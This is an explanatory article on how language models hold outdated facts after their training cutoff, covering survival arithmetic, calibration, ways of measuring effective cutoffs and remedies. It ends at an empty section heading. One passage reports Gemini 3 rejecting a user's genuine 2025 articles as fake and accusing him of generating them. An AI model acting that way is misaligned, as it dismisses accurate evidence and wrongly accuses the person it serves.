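# Stale Beliefs in Language Models After the Knowledge Cutoff

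## What is a knowledge cutoff, and when does old knowledge become a wrong belief?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, all older than the finished model. Its knowledge cutoff is the date, as stated by its developer, after which the training data contains little or no text. People keep using the model for months or years after that date, while ministers resign, prices rise and regulators change their rules. Some of what the model can state about these subjects was true when it was written but is now false.

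Training has two stages, which Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, describes on its Transparency Hub. In pretraining, the developer runs the program over the document collection and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further to turn the predictor into a useful assistant. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text behind Claude Opus 5, released on 23 July 2026, at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The text came from web crawls, licensed datasets, physical texts and the output of other models, among other sources. These datasets end at different dates. Anthropic lists a May 2026 cutoff for Opus 5 but collected some of the data as late as July 2026, so a cutoff marks roughly where the text thins out. A model's effective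 cutoff, the date up to which its answers on a given subject are current, can be earlier still.

Once training ends, the developer freezes the model's weights and releases it, and nothing users tell it afterwards changes those weights. Further training is possible in principle. But *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), which describes a test for dating what models know, notes that more training is often impractical for large models and risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new material damages knowledge or abilities the model already had. Major updates are therefore rare, and a model mostly stays as it was until a successor replaces it.

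Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. Anything newer has to come from the input, the text the model receives along with a question. Retrieval means fetching documents, by web search or from a database, and adding them to that input before the model answers. Developers sometimes also write news into the input by hand. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced one such notice from the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5. According to the notice, Anthropic suspended two other models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored them on 1 July, and Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". Without a notice or a search, the model has to rely on its parametric knowledge.

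### Cutoffs and knowledge ages in late 2026

Knowledge age is the time between a model's cutoff and when someone asks it a question. It is never zero, because post-training and safety testing take months.

OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a cutoff of 30 April 2026. The model debuted on 3 September, when Axios published *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the company's new frontier model. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists its cutoff as 18 May and its release date as 17 November. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four of the company's latest models. Anthropic announced the strongest of them, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's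 *Claude Fable 5* gives that older model a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the model's official description, is unusual in giving two dates. It states a cutoff of March 2026 but says the model's knowledge may be limited to January 2025 in some domains. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the description to 13 August 2026.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Knowledge age at release | Knowledge age on 5 December 2026 |
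|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 months | 5 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 months | 6½ months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | 13 August 2026 (date of model card) | 4½ months | 8 months (22 in some domains) |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months | 10 months |

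Where the developer names only a month, the ages are counted from the end of that month. These models are fairly new, and older ones stay in service. Anthropic promises not to retire Claude Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, when its knowledge will be more than 16 months old. In June 2026, Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023. A knowledge age of a year and a half is therefore not unusual.

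### An admitted gap, a stale belief and an invention

Suppose a country gets a new finance minister after a model's cutoff, and somebody asks the model who holds the post. The model may answer that it has no information that recent, which is an admitted gap, and the user has to look it up. It may name a person who never held the post, which is an invention. Or it may name the former minister as the present one, which is a stale belief: a claim that was true when the training text was written and is no longer true, but that the model still treats as current. "Belief" here is shorthand for how the model answers and reasons.

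Stale beliefs are harder to catch than fabricated ones. If a model names a former minister as the current one, a careless check may well confirm the error, because the name appears on thousands of pages, many of them undated. A quick check is enough to expose a made-up minister, whose name appears on no government website.

Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose training data they date to about October 2023, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers calls for action. The European Union had adopted that value as its biological limit in February 2024. The model relied on higher, less protective US thresholds, which the researchers describe as outdated, and expressed no doubt about whether its information was current. The researchers hadn't asked for a date or the latest rule, so the old knowledge entered as a premise of the advice, where a user would be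 unlikely to look for it. However, the error might not be due to age, since American and European limits are different laws and a model might cite the wrong one for other reasons.

Models vary widely in how often they admit that they don't know something. The same researchers asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the correct answer. For events after the last sharp drop in its accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about 95% of the questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b declined 32%, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, declined 13%.

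Most answers from the less cautious models were entirely wrong and earned no points. Gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.19 points per question in that period, so it earned a point or more on at most 19% of the questions. It attempted 68%, so it gave an entirely wrong answer on at least 49%, even though it had been explicitly invited to decline. For Gemma 3 4B, the same subtraction gives at least 73%.

These figures measure invention more than stale belief. One of the questions was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, which has no earlier answer for a model to repeat. Questions about who holds an office, or what a price or legal limit is, do have earlier answers. Ordinary accuracy tests tend not to separate the two kinds of error. Anthropic, for instance, asks its models factual questions on 41 subjects with no online lookup and marks each answer right, wrong or declined.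 Naming last year's minister and naming an invented one both count as wrong, although the first error calls for a model that takes account of the date and the second for one that guesses less.

### Why stale beliefs do not average out

Many language model errors are partly random. A model that gets a long multiplication wrong will often make a different mistake on the next attempt, so taking the most common of ten answers helps. If each numerical answer equals the truth plus a fixed bias b plus independent noise with variance σ², the average of n answers has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. Averaging more answers shrinks the noise term towards zero but does not change b².

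Stale beliefs are a form of bias because the mistakes all point towards the past. The training text contains the old state of affairs and cannot contain the new one. Asking the same model again does not correct the mistake, since the answer comes from the same weights, and asking another model does not help much if its cutoff is similar. All five models in the table above have cutoffs between January and June 2026. If a minister resigned in August 2026, all five would have the former minister in their weights. Their matching answers would look like strong confirmation, but they would all repeat the same outdated fact.

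Models are more useful for checking each other when their cutoffs are clearly different. If a model with a January cutoff and one with a June cutoff name different ministers, the most likely explanation is that the minister changed in between, and the newer model's answer deserves more trust. But this comparison can only detect changes that happened before the newest model's cutoff.

### How quickly facts expire

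A model cannot know from its weights which particular facts have changed since the cutoff. It may still be able to work out how many have. The simplest tool for this is the survival model that engineers use for the failure of machine parts. Suppose that a fact of some kind changes at a steady rate of λ times per year. Cut a period of t years into n short stretches, so that the chance of a change in each stretch is about λt/n. The fact survives the whole period if it survives every stretch, which has probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches

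P(still true after t years) = e^(−λt).

The average lifetime of such a fact is 1/λ years, so λ is 0.25 per year for an office that people hold for four years on average. At 18 months after the cutoff (t = 1.5), the chance that the holder at the cutoff is still in place is e^(−0.375), or about 69%. A model that names the old holders of a hundred such offices as current will get about 31 wrong, even if it learned every name correctly from its training text.

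The result depends on the kind of fact. If facts last one year on average, only 22% would still be true after the 18 months; if they last twenty years, 93% would. The age of the model's knowledge matters just as much. For an office held for four years on average, about 90% of the names Claude Fable 5.2 learned would still be correct, because its knowledge is now five months old. In the domains where Gemini 3.7 Flash's knowledge stops at January 2025, about 63% would be.

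### Correcting the confidence without any news

At 69% the old holder is still the best single guess, so the fault lies less in naming that person than in naming them with near certainty. The Brier score makes the cost of this visible. It is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. It runs from 0 to 1 and lower is better. (Some studies add up the squared differences for both outcomes, which gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

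Take one model that gives a probability of 98% that the old holder is still in office. That is a sensible figure for a reader of text from just before the cutoff, all of which treats the matter as settled. With a true chance of 69%, the expected score is

0.69 × (1 − 0.98)² + 0.31 × (0 − 0.98)² ≈ 0.30.

Nearly all of this comes from the 31% of cases in which the office has changed hands and the model pays 0.96 each time. A second model with exactly the same training text gives 69%, and its expected score is

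0.69 × (1 − 0.69)² + 0.31 × (0 − 0.69)² ≈ 0.21.

Someone who knew nothing about the office and always gave 50% would score 0.25. The confident model does worse than that, even though it has relevant knowledge.

If the true chance is q and the stated probability is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The squared term, here about 0.09, comes from overconfidence. A model can remove it without new information about the office if it knows today's date and roughly how long people keep such jobs, which the model can estimate from the plentiful evidence in its training text. The remaining 0.21 comes from not knowing whether this particular office changed hands, and only news can reduce it. A probability of 98% would have been right about one month after the cutoff.

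### Quantities that drift

Some facts change gradually. If a service's subscriber count grows by 20% a year, it is about 31% higher 18 months after the cutoff, so the figure at the cutoff is about 24% too low. The old value of a steadily rising quantity is always too low, and a running total or a record can never move back. When a quantity falls, the old value is too high. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5 and $8 for Claude Fable 5.2, so an old price for its Fable line overstates the current one.

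Lower confidence alone is a poor remedy here, because a wide margin of error around the old subscriber count is still centered on the wrong number. The model should multiply the old figure by 1.2^1.5 to carry the trend forward, then widen the margin because the growth rate may have changed.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The survival model assumes a constant chance of change, so a minister in their first month is as likely to leave next month as one in their tenth year. But many offices have fixed terms. If an election falls six months after the cutoff, the chance that the holder is still in office hardly changes until the election and then drops. A language model with the electoral calendar in its training data should use those dates instead of a smooth curve.

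It also assumes one rate for the whole group. If holders stay one year on average in half of the offices and seven years in the other half, the overall average is still four years. But only about 52% of the holders remain after 18 months, because most of those in the short-lived half have been replaced. It therefore makes more sense to use a λ specific to the kind of office.

The calculation also assumes that the model had the right name at its cutoff and that nobody who has left comes back. If the name was already out of date, 69% is too high. The chance that a former minister returns makes the true figure a little higher.

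Lastly, the formula applies to an office picked at random, but people ask who the finance minister is more often in the week after a resignation. When news prompts the question, the share of old answers that still hold is probably well below e^(−λt), so a model that is 69% confident in its old answer may still be overconfident.

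## Why is a model's knowledge often older than its stated cutoff?

The survival calculation counts from the stated cutoff and assumes that everything the model learned was current on that date, but tests often show that its knowledge is older. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has a stated cutoff of July 2024, but Pęzik and colleagues found that its answers about news get much worse for events from September 2023 onward. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, its knowledge was a year old by the stated cutoff and nearly two years old by the measured one. For an office that people hold for four years on average, using the measured cutoff lowers the share of names that are still correct from 78% to 62%.

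A model may give an outdated answer because its training text mentions the newer fact too rarely for the model to learn it, or not at all. The model may also have learned both the old fact and the new one, and still give the old one. The user sees the same answer in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the model has learned the newer fact, a better prompt may be enough to get it. If not, the fact has to come from new text.

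### Dating a model by the text it predicts best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff. Their test relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens after reading the ones before it, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Text that closely resembles something repeated many times in the training data has a low perplexity.

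Wikipedia suits this test because old versions of its pages remain available. The researchers took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited pages and collected one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest for each month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is sometimes broad, so the result is best read as a rough period. The method works without the training data, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which most commercial developers do not release.

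For some models the result matched the official date. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile, an open text collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest for that month. But RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, best predicted the versions from 2019, even though its training data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 65 billion weights all had their lowest perplexity at the same date, so a larger model trained on the same text is not more up to date by this measure.

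### Old pages in new crawls

To find the reason, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for copies of the Wikipedia pages and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. They had to index nearly 4 trillion tokens, and could do so only because some developers publish their data. The team also tested some closed models but could not verify those results, as Marc Marone explains in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from Ai2, the research institute behind the open OLMo models.

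Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web crawls. A crawl's date is when its pages were collected, and many of the pages are years older. A crawl from 2023 contains Wikipedia text that other sites copied in 2016 and never updated. RedPajama's training data included one fresh copy of Wikipedia, but more than 80% of the Wikipedia copies in the data were versions from before 2023.

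Developers try to remove duplicates, but their tools miss many. Cheng and colleagues found two documents in one widely used collection that differed only in their spacing, and exact copies in another. FalconRW's developers trained the model only on web pages and excluded everything hosted on wikipedia.org, but the data still contained Wikipedia text from other sites. Successive versions of a page are harder to catch because their text differs. A tool that removed every exact duplicate would still keep both the 2017 and 2023 versions of a page.

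A comparison of two sets of Pythia models comes close to an experiment. One set was trained on the Pile, which deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The other was trained on a version without the duplicates, and its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was earlier. The effective cutoff therefore depends on the number of copies as well as the date of the newest one.

### Dating a model by the news it can answer

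Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text's wording, which is only indirect evidence of how it will answer a question. The news test of Pęzik and colleagues measures answers directly and also works on commercial models. The researchers selected its 1,713 questions by hand from about 8,400 candidates, rejecting any that a reader could have answered before the event. They then put each model's scores in date order and ran an algorithm to find lasting drops. The algorithm splits the sequence wherever the average changes, and a penalty for each added split keeps it from reacting to noise.

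| Model | Developer's cutoff | Detected drops | Declined after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
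| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

The last drop comes within three months of the stated cutoff for five of these eight models, and five to ten months before it for the other three.

The earlier drops are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points out of 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have first trained the model on text up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of later text. But eleven models from nine companies show a drop dated either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended the text for a training stage within a week of each other. The questions may become harder at that point, or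 a web source that all nine companies use may contain less text from later dates.

### When a refusal looks like a cutoff

"I don't know" earns no points in this test. If a developer trains a model to decline questions about anything after a certain date, the model's scores will drop at that date even if it learned a good deal from later text.

Gemini 2.5 Flash may be declining questions it has learned the answers to. Its scores fall in June 2024, seven months before Google's stated cutoff, and it declines 99% of the questions about later events. When asked for its cutoff, it gives July 2024. Refusals cannot explain most of the gap for gpt-oss-120b, which declined only about a third of the later questions.

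Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model has to pick an answer. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 2,226 dated facts about US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one task the model only chose a value, and in another it also had to say whether it knew the value or was guessing. Within the period that OpenAI's GPT-5 knew well, it chose the right value for 75% of the facts it said it did not know. For later facts the figure was 33%, not far above the 27% expected from chance. Treating every admission of ignorance as missing knowledge would have greatly understated what GPT-5 knew.

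### One model family, four dates

Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for its Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models. Researchers have dated the knowledge of models in this family in four ways, and the results span more than four years.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the perplexity test on Llama 3.1 8B and got May 2019. They also tried something simpler. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 2021 there", and checked whether it expected a past verb ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). The first date at which the past tense loses is the model's implied present. For Llama 3.1 8B, a version of this test with months gave April 2023. On news questions, Llama 3.3 70B lasted until September 2023. But when Qian and colleagues asked the same model for exact monthly economic figures, its accuracy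 fell to chance after the middle of 2021.

These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A model can have its lowest perplexity on the 2019 wording of a Wikipedia page and still correctly name the winner of a 2022 election. It can correctly state that inflation fell in 2023 but fail to pick June's figure from four similar values. Across 13 models, the dates from the perplexity test were on average 2.7 years away from the end of the training data, while the years from the verb-tense test were on average less than one year away. van Adrichem and colleagues treat this distance as an error, which makes sense for finding out when a developer stopped collecting text. For someone who wants to know how current a model's facts are, the distance is a useful result, and the relevant date is the one for the subject they are asking about.

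### Where the decline starts and ends

Most of the models discussed so far are one to six years old. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test meant to keep up with newer ones. It has 9,000 multiple-choice questions on Chinese and US finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and the researchers plan to add a new set every month. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts flat at a high level, declines steadily, then stays flat at a low level. They defined the model's knowledge boundary as the first month at the low level.

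The boundary dates varied from model to model, and the test could locate some more precisely than others. Li and colleagues measure the date themselves because developers' stated dates differ in scope and definition, which makes them hard to compare. The stated date can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it.

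The boundary marks only the end of the decline, so a model whose boundary matches its cutoff may have started to lose accuracy months earlier. The questions also cover only finance, where recent text is plentiful. A good result there does not rule out older knowledge of other subjects, such as local government or building regulations.

### Why the last months are thin

Even a perfectly clean collection of training text would cover its final months poorly, because people keep writing about events long after they happen. A minister's appointment produces some news reports in the first week. Interviews, court cases, encyclopedia entries and thousands of passing mentions follow over the following years. If the text ends a month after the appointment, the model is trained on only the early reports.

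A simple count shows how large the imbalance can be. Suppose that web pages name the current holder of an office at a steady rate. The former minister served for m months, and the new one took over a months before the cutoff. Then the new minister's share of the pages is

a / (a + m).

If the old minister served four years and the new one has served six months, the new name's share is 6/54, or 11%. It reaches half only after the new minister has been in office for four years. In reality, the burst of coverage after an appointment raises the new name's share, while leftover copies of old pages in later crawls lower it.

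The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA 2's answers matched the facts of 2019 best, although its cutoff was September 2022. They suspected that the training data contained too little about the most recent years, but they did not examine the data.

The page count also suggests how the second cause could arise. A model may learn a name that has 11% of the mentions, yet still answer with a name from the other 89%.

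### Facts a model has learned but does not give

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict. Take a question q with an old answer and a newer one that replaced it. The model has a conflict if two things are true:

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, date) ≫ P(old | q, date)

The old answer is more probable when the question stands alone, and the newer one is much more probable when the question comes with a suitable date. When counting conflicts, however, the researchers required only that the newer answer score higher with the date, by any margin.

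The researchers collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The offices are head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. One example is the 2012 handover from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande as president of France. The old holder had to serve at least 180 days, so that the name had time to spread, and the new one had to start within about 60 days of the old one's end date. For each change, the researchers wrote a plain question ("Who is the...?") and a dated one ("As of..., who was the...?"), with a date from the new holder's term. They then compared the probabilities of the two names, averaged per token so that a long name was not at a disadvantage.

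A model that has never learned the new name cannot have a conflict about it. The researchers therefore included a change in the main rates only if the new name had an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a probability of about 5%) with the dated question. They marked the other changes as missing knowledge. This left 28% of the changes for the smallest model and 66% for the largest.

| Model | Changes kept | Conflicts among those kept | Recovered by a date | Flipped by patching |
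|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 7.1% | 78% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 8.5% | 79% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 10.3% | 81% | 82% |

Conflicts explain only a small part of the outdated answers in this collection. With the plain question, Llama 3.1 8B gave the old name a higher probability for 54% of all the changes. Only 7% of all the changes were conflicts before the filter, so a date did not help in roughly six out of seven of those cases. The 54% may partly reflect ignorance of both names, because many of the offices are obscure and a model that hardly knew either name would be expected to favor the old one about half the time.

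Conflicts were more common for prominent offices. Llama 3.1 8B had a conflict for 23.5% of the changes of head of state, about three times its overall rate. Training text covers these offices most heavily, so the model has had the chance to learn both the old and new officeholders' names. People are also most likely to ask about these offices.

The dates of the changes fit the idea that training data contains little text from the last months before the cutoff. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. Only Llama 3.1 8B, which has the latest data of the four, still had many for changes from 2022 onward. Plausibly, the training data doesn't mention the newest changes at all, mentions those from a few years earlier less often than the facts they replaced, and mentions the oldest changes often enough to outweigh the outdated facts.

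Of the 1,287 changes that produced a conflict in at least one model, only six produced one in all four. A second model might therefore help even if its cutoff is similar, provided it has learned the newer name.

### What a date in the prompt does

The simplest remedy is to put a year in front of the question, as in "In 2021:". This made the newer name more probable in 61% to 81% of the conflicts, and it left 93% to 98% of the model's answers unchanged in a control group without conflicts. An instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact recovered the newer name in only 15% to 42% of the conflicts. A specific year apparently helps to select the right training text in a way that the word "current" does not, perhaps because pages of every age present their facts as current.

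A success rate as high as 61% to 81% was to be expected, because Hossain and colleagues had selected cases in which a dated question brought out the newer name, and then tested them with a date in slightly different words. They also chose the date knowing when the change had happened. The experiment does not show whether adding today's date works as well, since the model has little or no text for the current year.

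The result is also limited to a choice between two names. When the researchers let the models write freely, the date produced the newer name in only 1% to 15% of conflicts, while the plain question produced it in 0% to 21%. These rates are low in large part because all four were base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training and often continue a question without answering it. For example, when asked for the head of state of Sri Lanka, one replied that it was the President instead of giving a name.

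### Copying the dated state into the plain question

The researchers also looked for the conflict inside the models. These models process text through 28 or 32 layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, which the next layer uses as input. The researchers used a method called activation patching, running the model once with the dated question and once with the plain one. They copied the last token's list at one layer from the dated run into the plain run, then let the plain run continue from there. If the answer changed, the copied numbers contained something that affects whether the model gives the old name or the new one.

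Copying the state at the most effective layer switched the answer to the newer name in 72% to 85% of the conflicts. The effective layers were all in the upper part of the network. Since the weights and the plain question stayed the same, the change must come from the copied state. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the most effective layer was the last one. The numbers there largely determine the next word, so copying them is close to copying the answer.

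A second intervention avoids that problem. Hossain and colleagues averaged the difference between the dated and plain runs over many conflicts, then added that same average to each plain run. This moved between 29% and 62% of conflicts to the newer name, depending on the model, while a random change of the same size moved between 18% and 31%. The advantage was large for Qwen 2.5 7B (62% against 18%) and small for Mistral 7B (29% against 24%). This is moderate evidence that the models represent the choice between old and new names in a common way across many offices.

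### Conflicts are hard to spot

All these recovery rates apply to conflicts that the researchers had already identified, which required knowing both names. A user would not know both, so Hossain and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize a conflict from the model's internal numbers as it processed the plain question.

They measured the classifier's quality by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen conflict a higher score than a randomly chosen question without one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Theirs reached between 0.47 and 0.66 on offices it had not seen in training. For Mistral 7B, the best case, it flagged 146 of 1,337 test questions, but only 16 of those were conflicts, and it missed 55 other conflicts.

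The study has other limitations. The four models have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. The conflict rate rose from the smallest model to the largest, but the models also differ in training data and cutoff, so it is unclear whether size caused the increase. The study covers only offices with a single holder. It relies on Wikidata's dates, and the researchers had not finished checking a sample of 200 records by hand.

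### Earlier attempts to move a model's present

Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can contain more recent knowledge than its answers normally show. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. For each year, they scored the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. The largest LLaMA 2 model scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 but 55.9 against whichever year fitted best, because many of its answers were out of date but had once been correct.

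Adding "as of year 2022" and a few example answers raised the 2022 score to 27.4. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples, raised it to 27.9 with no date in the question, which is the 62% improvement Zhao and colleagues report. The training examples came from different Wikipedia pages than the test questions, and the model did not improve more on test questions that resembled those examples. When the researchers fine-tuned on answers from random years, the shift towards the present disappeared. So the model had mostly learned which period to answer from, and hardly any new facts. The score for the best-fitting year barely changed, and the 2022 score was still half as high.

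Later researchers tried to make this shift without training. *TARDIS* (2025) takes the average internal state for text from the target period, subtracts the average for text from the training period, and adds the difference to the model's internal state as it runs. This is close to the fixed change that Hossain and colleagues used two years after *Set the Clock*.

The verb-tense researchers found that such a shift may affect only part of a model's behavior. They told a small OLMo 2 model what year it was in its standing instructions. After fine-tuning with such instructions, the model repeated the correct year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched the target year for only 1.7%. In nine newer models from two other families, the tenses matched for at most 53% of the target years. A model can therefore state today's date correctly and still write as if it were some years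 earlier.

### Which remedy fits which cause

If the training text lacks the newer fact, rewording the question won't produce it, and the fact has to come from retrieval or more training. Developers can also prevent some of the problem when they assemble the data. The Pile's makers moved their models' Wikipedia knowledge to March 2020 by repeating the copy they wanted. Repetition affects only the model's knowledge of the repeated source, so a developer would have to do the same separately for tax codes and medical guidelines. Ai2 suggests training on fresher data and filtering out old versions of the same document more strictly.

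Continued training feeds new text to an existing model and can add many facts at once. It risks catastrophic forgetting, and, as in the original training, a few months of new text must compete with years of older text, which is already in the weights. It can also change how a model behaves when it does not know something. Pęzik and colleagues compared Mistral Small 3.2 with PLLuM, which other developers made from it by continued training. The original declined nearly every question about events in 2025. PLLuM earned full marks on only 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and the researchers attributed even those to guessing and grading errors. The difference probably comes from PLLuM's weaker training to decline, so developers should retest a model's refusals after continued training.

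Editing the weights is more selective. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT make a small change to particular weights so that the model answers a certain kind of prompt differently, for example by giving a new minister's name. But someone has to know about the change first, and could then put it in the prompt instead. An edit may also leave related behavior unchanged. When van Adrichem and colleagues used ROME to change the year that OLMo 2 states, the model gave the new year for all eight targets, but the year implied by its verb tenses stayed between 2020 and 2023. MEMIT brought the year implied by the tenses to within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Editing a minister's name could similarly leave the model describing the predecessor's policies as current, although this was not tested here.

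A model that has learned the newer fact but gives the old one may not need more text. Adding a date to the prompt takes almost no effort and can shift the model towards the newer fact, and fine-tuning it towards the latest year it knows well can make that shift permanent. There is no reliable way yet to tell whether a model holds both facts or is missing the newer one, so it makes sense to include a date every time and look up anything important. When lookup isn't possible, the safest course is to measure the age of the model's knowledge from its effective cutoff on the subject and lower confidence in its answers accordingly.

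## Can a model tell that time has passed since its training?

To lower its confidence in old facts by the right amount, a model needs today's date, its own cutoff, and some idea of which facts have probably changed in between. It can have one of these without the others. For example, it may repeat the correct date from its prompt but misstate its cutoff by a year and name last year's finance minister as the current one without hedging.

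### Why training text contains no "now"

Each training document treats the time it was written as the present. An article from 2015 calls one person the current finance minister, and an article from 2023 gives the title to someone else. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting both, so it learns to continue each article as of the year it was written. A better guess at when people will later use the model would not improve any of these predictions.

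Before post-training, a model may therefore have no settled answer when asked the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues put this question to the smaller OLMo 2 model in ten ways. Its training text ran to December 2023, but its answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. The average probability it gave to its answer rose from 6% to 60%.

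The researchers then changed the example conversations to find out where 2023 came from. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still consistently gave one year, 2021. When they kept those examples but added 200 to all the four-digit numbers, the model gave the year as 2223. So the examples teach the model to give a specific year, and the years mentioned in them largely determine which one. Because developers collect these examples before release, the model's answer tends to be near the cutoff.

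The present implied by a model's verb tenses comes from pretraining. OLMo 2 was trained on a large web collection, then on a smaller, selected one. The researchers counted how often phrases such as "In 2021 there" came before a past verb and how often before a present or future one. Past verbs stopped being more common at 2020 in the first collection and at 2024 in the second. The larger model's implied present was 2022 after the first stage and 2024 after the second.

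A model without a calendar could still make a better guess than its cutoff. If a developer releases a model r months after the cutoff and people use it evenly over the next s months, the average knowledge age when someone asks a question is

r + s/2.

For Claude Fable 5, r is about 4 months and s is at least 12 months, which gives about 10 months. With a January 2026 cutoff, the best single guess for the date of an undated question is early December 2026.

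### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had tried it a day earlier, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a long review of the model, quotes Karpathy's account of telling it that the year was 2025. The model replied that this must be a trick or an elaborate joke. When Karpathy supplied articles and images from that year, the model called them all fake, accused him of generating them with AI, and listed the "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries. It found similar faults in the thumbnails of a Google Image search. Karpathy then noticed that the model's search tool was switched off. Once it was on, the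 model looked up the news and accepted the date.

A model can reasonably trust its own search results more than text a user has pasted in, since users can make things up. The mistake was in the model's starting assumption about the year. Suppose it begins with a probability of 0.1% that the year is 2025, and the articles are 100 times as likely to exist if it is. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises only to about 9%, so a hoax is still more likely. If the model begins at 90%, the same articles raise the probability to 99.9%. The model should have started with a high probability, because no outside user could have been talking to it while people were still writing its training text.

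The episode is one person's anecdote about a pre-release model. Karpathy suspected that it was an earlier version with "a stale system prompt" (outdated standing instructions from the developer). If those instructions contained an old date, the model was partly following them. But other people soon saw similar behavior in the released model, even with the correct date in its instructions.

### True news treated as fiction or as a test

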